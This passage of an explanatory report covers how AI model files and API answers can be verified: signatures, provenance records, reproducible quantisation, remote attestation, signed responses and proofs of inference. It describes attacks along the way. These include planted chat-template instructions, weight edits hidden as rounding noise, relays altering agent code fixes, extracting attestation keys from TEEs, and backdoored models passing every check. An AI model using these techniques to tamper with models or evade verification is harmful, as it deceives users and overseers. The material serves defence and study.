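Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log. The log combines the digests of its entries in pairs and keeps pairing the results until a single digest remains. Changing an old entry would change that final digest, so nobody can rewrite the log without being detected. To prove that a log of a billion entries contains a certain signature, Sigstore needs to supply only about 30 digests, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

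The log helps developers discover signatures they didn't make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who releases a model under the company's name. The company could find that signature, but only if someone checks the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the page for its signing program, advises developers to watch the log for uses of their own identity.

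To check a model, the user gives the program the files, the signature and the identity of the expected signer. The program checks that the certificate belongs to that identity and that the log contains the signature. It then recomputes every digest and compares the results with the manifest. IBM tells users of its Granite models to require a particular IBM email address. If users accepted any valid signature, they would also accept files signed by a stranger.

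The signature check protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on models whose publishers had signed the weights but not the templates and settings. The attacker could change the unsigned files without affecting the signature. Signing the whole release and checking all of it before use prevents the attack.

### When to check the signature

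A model file can change after it is checked, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends checking it just before loading. Company servers often don't work this way. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used system for running models on groups of servers. Security software can inspect a job before KServe starts it, but usually only the model's address is available at that point. KServe downloads the file afterwards, and whoever controls the storage can replace it in the meantime.

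Kliukovkin proposed checking the file in the component that downloads it. For a 140-gigabyte model, computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Computing it afterwards added 53%, from 37 minutes to 57, because the computer had to read the whole file again. Delivery time is therefore a poor reason to skip the digest check, at least for a new download.

Under this proposal, the model wouldn't start if its signature were missing, since an attacker who can replace a model can also delete the signature beside it. KServe's developers were still reviewing the idea in July 2026.

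### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. In October 2025, Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* announced signatures for all its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM also signs Granite models.

Google has tested signing on Kaggle, its model hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. The hub then checked the signature and displayed the result. This is easier for developers, but users have to trust the hub's account system.

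Signing a model before uploading it gives more protection if someone breaks into the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported in July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and gained access to several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. Users could check this themselves if the model's developer had signed it, but otherwise had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

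A well-known company may sign a model that it didn't develop. For example, NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* shows how to use NVIDIA's certificate to check a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that it matches Meta's release. The copy's version label includes "tool-calling-fix", which suggests that it differs from the original.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many model downloads users check. The number is probably small, because checking takes effort. NVIDIA's instructions have the user install two programs and then follow six steps. Kliukovkin found that companies that check signatures when downloading models still had to set this up by hand. There also seems to be no recent count of signed models on Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covered Hugging Face, but it came out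 more than a year before OMS.

### Records for converted models

The developer's signature no longer matches the file once somebody quantises or fine-tunes the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each such change requires new digests and a new signature. Whoever made the change can sign the new file, but that signature doesn't link it to the original, whereas a provenance record can.

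Software developers already have formats for these records. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement that contains a file's digest and a claim about the file. The signer can choose the type of claim, such as a build record or a test result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a claim for builds, with fields for the inputs and their digests, the settings, the system that ran the build, and the start and finish times. SLSA also grades how hard the record would be to forge. A developer can write a basic record by hand, but a stronger one comes from a separate build service that the developer can't easily manipulate.

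An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as the base model, datasets and software, along with its licence and known limitations. If researchers find that a dataset contains poisoned documents, a company with complete lists can search those lists for affected models.

Most public models don't come with enough information to trace their history. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some models may not have named a base model because their developers trained them from scratch, but every model had training data.

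Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every bill had the format's required fields, but details such as limitations and safety risks were often missing. A company that asks only for a valid bill could receive one that is nearly useless. The program that generated the bills copied its information from the models' pages, so any false claim there would end up in the bill.

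### Repeating a conversion

Suppose a lab signs and publishes a model with 16-bit weights, file A. A converter uses tool T to turn A into a 4-bit GGUF file, B, and signs a record that contains:

- the digests of A and B
- the exact version of T and how the converter built it
- the precision chosen for each tensor
- the digest of the calibration file, which tells T which weights matter most

The buyer checks both signatures, runs T on A with the same settings and calibration file, and compares the digest of the result with B's. If the digests match, T produces B from those inputs, and the buyer doesn't have to trust the converter's claim that it does.

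Suppose the converter slipped a malicious instruction into the chat template, as Mir2k did. B contains the template, so its digest no longer matches that of the buyer's copy. The buyer can then compare the files part by part, see that the tensors all match but the templates differ, and read the extra instruction. This comparison would also expose a trojan added after the last tensor.

The conversion tool can record in the model file where the calibration file was stored on the converter's computer. This path will differ even between honest copies, so the buyer has to ignore it when comparing them.

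Liu and Tsai checked whether anyone could repeat the conversion of popular models. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which had suitable files. For 148 of these, the source weights and any calibration file seemed to be available. But none of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. All of them left out how the person converting the model had built the conversion tool, including the compiler settings and the type of processor.

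These details matter because they can affect rounding. To compute a × b + c, some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once at the end. The small difference can change the scale the tool uses for a block of weights, and so the numbers it stores. One compiler setting made the two types of processor in the main test produce the same output in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, that setting was not the default in llama.cpp, the software that most GGUF converters use.

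Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files made from four Qwen models. With only the information on the models' pages, they reproduced one. After they added the precision of each tensor and the right compiler setting, seven matched exactly on a standard PC processor. They also tried to recreate one model's calibration file from the same text, but got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. People who convert models therefore need to publish the calibration file itself.

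If a check accepts small differences, an attacker could hide changes among them. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai estimated that about two million small, scattered edits could pass as ordinary rounding differences. A few well-chosen edits were enough to do harm. By slightly changing the numbers for a single word, the researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the change.

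Checking a random part of the file doesn't solve this either. If an attacker has changed one block out of four million, a buyer who checks 40,000 blocks has a 1% chance of finding it. Liu and Tsai instead suggest that independent groups repeat whole conversions and publish the results in a public log, so that ordinary users don't have to repeat the conversions themselves. Exact repetition can work on a large scale. In continuous tests by Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, more than 96% of software packages come out identical when volunteers rebuild them.

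### Why fine-tuning is harder to repeat

Converting a model takes one pass through the weights, but fine-tuning changes them over hundreds or thousands of steps. Each step involves long sums, and the order of addition affects the rounding. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Graphics chips split sums among many parallel units, and the order can vary from run to run. A small difference in one step affects all the later ones.

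Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training and usually works only with the same chips and software. The buyer would also need the training data, which may be private medical records or a company's main asset.

A signed training log could partly replace repeating the whole training run. The fine-tuner would record digests of the data, the settings and a series of intermediate checkpoints. An auditor with access to the data could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training. The results would probably not match exactly, so the auditor would have to allow small differences, which leaves room for hidden changes. A dishonest fine-tuner could also leave poisoned examples out of the log, and the auditor would notice only by repeating a stretch that used them.

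Attested training makes the log harder to fake. The fine-tuner runs the training in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. The hardware then signs the digests of the data, code and finished weights. Erfan and colleagues list several systems that follow these approaches, including AIBoMGen, which signs a bill of materials during training, and Atlas, Laminator and AICert, which rely on secure hardware.

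Buyers can't yet assume that a model will come with such records. Sharif has submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The draft describes a chain of signatures from the training data to each of a model's answers. It is one person's proposal and has not been adopted as a standard. Even perfect proof that a fine-tuner used a certain dataset wouldn't show that the dataset was clean.

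### Four hard cases

**A malicious uploader can sign under their own name.** Mir2k could have logged in to Sigstore with a new Google account and given the infected models a valid signature. CoSAI says buyers should first decide whose signatures they accept and stop trusting anyone who makes false claims. This works against someone with a reputation to lose, but Mir2k could open another account. A company that accepts models only from a short list of signers would have been safe, but it would also have excluded most honest hobbyists.

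If a thief signs a model file with a stolen key or login, the signature looks just like the developer's. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) makes the same point about software libraries, where a release uploaded with a stolen password gets the same registry signature as a real one. A provenance record can help, because a buyer can require that the file come from the developer's usual build system. But the record will look normal if the thief controls that system too.

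Sigstore's temporary keys are meant to limit how long a thief can keep signing. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw that gave a thief permanent signing access from one stolen login token. The public log would still have contained the thief's signatures, but this protects users only if the developer notices them and warns people.

A recorded digest can reveal that someone changed a file after a review. It would have exposed Mir2k's switch to malicious chat templates, but a signature would not have, because Mir2k could have signed the new version too. But as *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains, a recorded digest can't show that the file was right to begin with.

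Kliukovkin warns that an attacker who controls the storage could also replace a model with an older version that the developer did sign, perhaps one with a known flaw. To prevent this, the buyer has to check the version as well as the signer.

If a lab unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data, the signatures are still valid and a buyer who repeats the conversion still gets a match, just as when a lab plants a backdoor on purpose. Provenance records help only after someone discovers the problem, when they can show which other models used the same data or descend from the same weights.

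The table shows what each piece of evidence can establish, assuming that nobody has stolen the signer's key or login.

| Evidence | Integrity | Identity | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature | Yes | Yes, if the buyer knows the developer's real signing identity | No |
| Converter's signature | Yes, for the converted file | No; the label may be false | No |
| Conversion that the buyer has repeated | Yes | Yes, if the developer also signed the original | No |
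| Signed AI bill of materials | Only if it includes digests | Partly; it relies on the publisher's word | No, but it can help trace a known problem |
| Reviewer's signed test result | Yes, for the version reviewed | Only if the reviewer checked it | Partly; only for what the reviewer tested |

### Who could require signatures and records

Model hubs are in the best position to make signing common, because they could sign uploads automatically, as Kaggle's prototype did, and display the signer's name next to the model's. Users could then have seen that the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter lacked OpenAI's signature, whatever its listed download count. But hubs that refused unsigned models would lose many of their existing ones, so they are more likely to start by labeling models as signed or unsigned than by banning the unsigned ones.

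Corporate buyers can set stricter rules for their own servers. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) set up a group of servers that read each model's bill of materials before running it. The servers rejected a model because of its licence, even though its signature was valid. A company could use a similar rule to reject models with no named base model, or converted files that nobody has independently reproduced.

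Governments could put the same conditions in their contracts. In January 2026, however, the White House budget office withdrew a general requirement for software suppliers to attest that they follow secure development practices, and left each agency to decide what evidence to demand. The House committee chairs' call for a standard on recording where models come from is only a recommendation.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, they will also have to take care when using other people's components and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the main ones. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and sells it can become subject to the same duties.

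The Act doesn't prescribe OMS or any other signature format, but these tools can help companies comply. OpenSSF's *From Sigstore to CRA Readiness* (2026) describes how Sylva, an open-source cloud project, uses Sigstore and SLSA to prepare for the Act.

Many of the people who convert models will fall outside the Act. It generally exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business, and merely hosting such software doesn't make a hub a seller. It also defines software as computer code, so it's unclear whether the Act covers a file that contains only weights. The Act will mostly affect model files through the companies that build them into products, because those companies will be responsible for what they include.

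The EU's AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers must document how they trained the model and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

Someone who modifies a model can also become responsible for these duties, but only for the modification. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would mean further training on about 5 trillion. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of medical text would use one fifty-thousandth of that amount, but that is more than enough to plant a backdoor. Quantising a model involves no further training, so converters are unlikely to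 reach the threshold.

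## Attestation for models that run on someone else's servers

Signatures and repeated conversions help people who download a model, but customers who buy API access have no file to examine. The software on the server may also change from one day to the next. These customers need evidence about the running system, and ideally about the particular answer they received.

### How remote attestation works

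Remote attestation lets a customer check which program a distant computer is running before sending it data. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which even the computer's operating system can't read or change. Verified boot also checks software, but inside the device, where a distant customer can't see the result.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how attestation works. When the processor loads a program into the TEE, it computes a digest of the exact program, called a measurement. The customer's software sends the server a random number. The processor puts the measurement, the random number and the program's public encryption key into a short statement and signs it with a key that traces back to the hardware's manufacturer.

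The customer's software checks that the signature came from genuine hardware and that the random number is the one it just sent, so an old statement can't be reused. It also compares the measurement with a value published in advance. If everything matches, it encrypts the customer's data so that only the program in the TEE can read it. If the operator has changed even one line of the program, the measurement won't match and the software sends nothing.

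The published value is useful only if somebody knows what the program does. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can read it, compile it and confirm the measurement. But a program could get a valid attestation and still copy every conversation to an advertiser. It could also download new code after the processor had measured it, much as the certified TV boxes with XCPE did after their first boot.

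### What an AI service has to add

An attested program could still load the wrong model, because the weights are usually separate from the program that runs them. The program therefore has to compute the digest of the weights and include it in a signed statement, or load only weights whose digest is written into its code.

Customers can compare this digest with the developer's own if the model is open. For a model with secret weights, such as GPT-6 Astra, the digest shows only whether the weights have changed, unless an outside tester has recorded the digest of the version it examined. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how customers could then tell whether they were using the evaluated model or a modified version, and calls this technically feasible with current methods.

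Large models mostly run on graphics chips (GPUs), which the main processor's TEE doesn't protect, so the GPU needs its own built-in key and measurements. The program in the TEE has to check the GPU's signed statement and encrypt everything that passes between the two chips.

The statement must also cover the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and settings such as temperature. If a relay ran the real Gemini 2.5 Flash with less reasoning, as three relays may have done, the digest of the model's weights would still be correct.

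Finally, the customer needs evidence that the attested server produced the answer they received. Otherwise, an operator could attest one server and send the questions to another. The program can provide this evidence by signing digests of the question and the answer with a key that the attestation covers.

### Apple's servers and confidential GPUs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known AI service built around remote attestation. It handles requests too demanding for an iPhone's own chip. Apple records measurements of its server software in a public log, and the phone encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Outside researchers can download the software and look for flaws. Apple was able to build the check into every phone because it makes both the phones and the servers, whereas most API customers would have to install extra software.

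Other companies can combine a TEE in an Intel or AMD processor with a GPU that supports confidential computing, such as Nvidia's H100. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich found that this protection reduced throughput on an H100 by 4% to 8%, and that the loss shrank as the server handled more text at once.

### Responses signed by the model's maker

A developer could also sign each response, so that a relay couldn't alter it without breaking the signature. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why agents need something like this. In one of its experiments, a model correctly fixed a bug in Django, a tool for building websites. The relay changed one function name in the fix, from "conditional_escape" to "mark_safe", which let attackers insert scripts into web pages. Claude Code applied the altered fix, every test passed, and the agent reported success.

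The researchers also altered solutions to a large set of programming problems. Of the altered solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the planted weakness. The best detector that looked for suspicious content caught 30% of them, because the altered code was valid and plausible.

Luo and colleagues' defence, sign-c, signs the parts of a response that an agent acts on, such as tool calls. Honest relays often reorder fields or change the spacing, which would break a signature on the whole response, so sign-c puts those parts into a standard form before signing them. A small program on the user's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. The program also keeps a record of which services should sign their responses, so a relay can't avoid the check by deleting the signature.

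In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and none of the 694 genuine ones. It added about 3 milliseconds to calls that typically took 18 seconds. The researchers had to add the signatures in their own gateway, so the tests don't show how sign-c would work with a real provider's systems. Because sign-c doesn't sign ordinary prose, a relay could still change the dose in an answer to a medical question.

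*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signing the whole response together with a digest of the question. Without the digest, a relay could send the developer a different question and return the signed answer to that one. The customer can also have AEX record that a field was absent, so that a relay can't add a list of tools to the request undetected.

Most answers arrive a few words at a time. AEX combines the digest of each piece with a running digest of everything before it, so removing or reordering a piece changes the final value. The customer can also tell if someone has cut the answer short, because the final signature never arrives.

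Relays sometimes have good reasons to edit signed responses, but editing breaks the developer's signature. A company's relay might remove phone numbers from answers, for example. AEX handles this with signed receipts. If the developer signed an answer with digest A and the customer received one with digest B, the relay has to supply a receipt that links A to B. The customer's software accepts the answer only if it trusts both signers. The receipt shows who changed the answer, but not whether the relay removed only the phone numbers.

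In Guan's prototype, checking a response typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, but all the tests ran on one computer with a simulated model. AEX also relies on the signer's honesty, because it doesn't prove which weights produced the answer or whether the provider added a hidden prompt.

### Recomputing the answer

Someone with a trusted copy of the weights can check an answer by running the model again, but the same model can produce different text from one run to the next. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which one Qwen model gave 80 different answers to a question asked 1,000 times, even with random word choice turned off. Small rounding differences, which depend on what else the server is processing, changed the wording.

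A method called Token-DiFR allows for these differences. A language model scores every possible next token. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can generate the same noise.

Suppose "red" scores 2.0 and "blue" scores 1.5, and the noise adds 0.1 to "red" and 0.9 to "blue". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model writes "blue". A checker whose rounding differs slightly might get 2.09 and 2.41, and would also pick "blue". If the provider returned "red", the checker would record a gap of 0.32. Honest providers occasionally produce a small gap when two totals nearly tie, but a provider running a different model produces larger gaps more often.

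In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. When honest providers used different GPUs, the method was less sensitive and, with one model, had trouble detecting a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

Token-DiFR requires no extra computation from the provider. The checker has to run the model, but can process a finished answer in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run this check on an open model such as Kimi. For Claude Opus 5, the checker would have to be Anthropic or someone it trusted with the weights. The checker also sees the conversation, so the method suits test questions better than private ones.

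Other methods require more evidence from the provider. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends compact fingerprints of the model's internal signals along with the answer. A similar method in *DiFR* needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation. But a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the right model and send the resulting fingerprints, which would match even though the model had not generated the text.

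### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference lets a customer check an answer without repeating the computation or trusting the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how the provider first commits to a model, which it can do by publishing a value computed from the weights. This value doesn't reveal the weights but prevents the provider from switching to others later. With each answer, the provider then sends a proof that the committed model produced it.

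A simple example shows how to check a computation with less work than doing it again. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a provider multiplies table A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by table B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It reports table C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The customer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying B by them gives (17, 23), and multiplying A by that result gives (63, 143). Multiplying C by the random numbers also gives (63, 143), so C passes. If the provider had reported 21 instead of 22 in C, multiplying C by them would have given (61, 143), and the check would have failed. An incorrect table rarely passes if the customer picks from a large range of numbers. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. Proof systems use more elaborate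 checks of this kind that cover the whole model and hide the weights.

The customer can check the proof quickly, but the provider takes far longer to produce it than to produce the answer. *DiFR* cites a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a proof for a 2,000-token answer would take two months. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than running a model normally.

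Anthropic released a much faster system, FlashProve, in November 2026. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the system's overhead as 70 to 95 times. An answer that took 10 seconds to compute would need about 12 to 16 minutes of extra work on the same hardware. That is too slow for every message in a chat, but a bank could use FlashProve to check a small sample of answers.

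A rival system, Attestable, may be faster still. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that its makers claimed 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100. As of August, outsiders could not repeat the benchmark, and the makers had not said which proof system they used.

| Approach | What it can prove | Measured cost | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
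| Trusted execution environment | Which program ran, and which weights if the program reports their digest | 4% to 8% less throughput on an H100 | The company running the model |
| Signed responses | That the developer's service issued the signed parts | About 3 milliseconds per call | The developer |
| Recomputation (Token-DiFR) | That the answer fits the claimed weights and settings | Nothing extra for the provider; the checker runs the model again | Someone with the weights, and a provider that shares the seed |
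| Proof of inference | That the committed weights produced the answer | 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation | The company running the model |

### Relays that attest themselves

A relay can offer attestation without help from the model's developer. Xie and colleagues built a relay called AEGIS, which handles conversations only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The operator's other software manages accounts and billing, but it can access only encrypted text and token counts. The list of providers that may receive a conversation is part of the measured program, so the operator can't send it elsewhere.

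Xie and colleagues tried the four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues described, including altered commands and stolen credentials. All four worked on an ordinary relay, and none worked on AEGIS. AEGIS added about 6 milliseconds to small requests, including 2 for the TEE and related checks. It added 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request, such as one with several images. Models typically took about a second to answer.

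The part of AEGIS that handles conversations has only 851 lines of code, which makes it easier to review. The researchers planted ten flaws to see whether coding agents could find them. Claude Code found all ten, and Codex found eight.

AEGIS's operator can still see the sizes of the encrypted pieces, which can reveal the length of each token as the model writes. Other researchers have reconstructed parts of conversations from such lengths. AEGIS also can't show what the provider does with a request. If the provider is itself a relay, that relay would have to be attested too.

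AEGIS passes requests on unchanged, but many relays are useful because they choose between providers. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) let the customer set rules for that choice. A customer might require the relay to try provider A first and use provider B only if A times out. If the relay goes straight to B to save money, it breaks the rules, even though B is an approved provider.

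A program in a TEE enforces the rules. When the answer is complete, it signs a record of the providers it tried, the tokens the successful provider reported, the expected charge and a digest of the answer. It calculates the charge as

charge = [pᵢ(nᵢ − n_c) + p_c·n_c + pₒ·nₒ] / 1,000,000

where nᵢ is the number of input tokens, n_c is how many of them were cached, nₒ is the number of output tokens, and each p is the matching price per million tokens. Suppose a request has 10,000 input tokens, 4,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens, at prices of $5, $0.50 and $25. The charge is then 4.45 cents. A relay that billed for thousands of extra tokens would contradict its own signed record. But the calculation depends on an honest provider, and as Wu and colleagues point out, signing a token count doesn't prove that anyone counted correctly.

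In tests on one computer without a TEE, this system added 0.44 milliseconds to the slowest 5% of requests. Wang and Tian also sent 30 live requests through a TEE on Amazon's cloud, and all 30 produced a valid record. Each request used only one provider, so the live test did not cover switching between providers. The record arrives after the answer, and a dishonest operator can withhold it, so an agent should wait for a valid record before doing anything it can't undo, such as making a payment.

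### What customers could check by late 2026

In November 2026, the major developers' ordinary APIs still seem to have lacked the cryptographic checks that Liu and colleagues had described as missing in April. Luo and colleagues reported in May that providers attached nothing to their responses that would let a customer verify them. Wu and colleagues found that none of the relay services they tested in October offered signing or attestation.

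In November, Anthropic wrote that users still couldn't check which model had answered them. FlashProve is a step towards letting them check, but it is a research prototype, not a feature of the Claude API. Constantin (2026) calls it "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

Some smaller services are further ahead. Wang and Tian mention a relay by OpenGradient that runs in a TEE and signs its responses. Xie and colleagues note that existing attested relays let customers check the attestation only after they have sent their data. A check at that point can't protect a password they have already sent, but it can still stop an agent from running an altered command.

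### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each one, the attacker puts a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the data it sends to memory, but the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. WireTap and TEE.fail used these repetitions to work out the secret keys that sign attestations, with equipment costing less than $1,000.

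An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement about any program, including one that runs outside a TEE. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can extract keys from recent Intel processors and can also pass off unprotected work on an Nvidia GPU as protected. A relay operator could use the same method to read every conversation while customers' checks continued to pass.

Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Xie and colleagues also exclude such attacks from their guarantees, as do Wang and Tian, and noze reports that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the H100. This limit is reasonable if a relay rents its servers from a large cloud company, because the relay's operator never touches them, but an operator who owns the servers can open them. Before relying on attestation, a customer needs to know who has physical access to the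 hardware, which the signed statement usually doesn't show.

The customer also has to trust the company that made the hardware. A chip maker could sign a false statement, or a government could force it to. With Private Cloud Compute, Apple designs the chips and runs the service, so its attestations are weak evidence that Apple itself is honest. Videostrong posed a similar problem because it could sign its own malware.

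Recomputation and proofs of inference avoid this dependence on the chip maker but take more computation. For most relay customers, though, trusting Intel or Amazon is much better than trusting an operator they can't identify.

### When the genuine model has a backdoor

Like file signatures, all four approaches can work correctly and still pass a model with a backdoor. A TEE would report the right digest, the developer's signature would be valid, and a proof of inference would pass. A checker who repeated the computation would get the same harmful answer.

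Attestation still makes testing for backdoors more useful. If every customer checks the digest of the weights, a dishonest relay can't serve the real model only to auditors. If researchers later find a backdoor in one version, customers who kept their signed records can work out which of their past answers came from that version.
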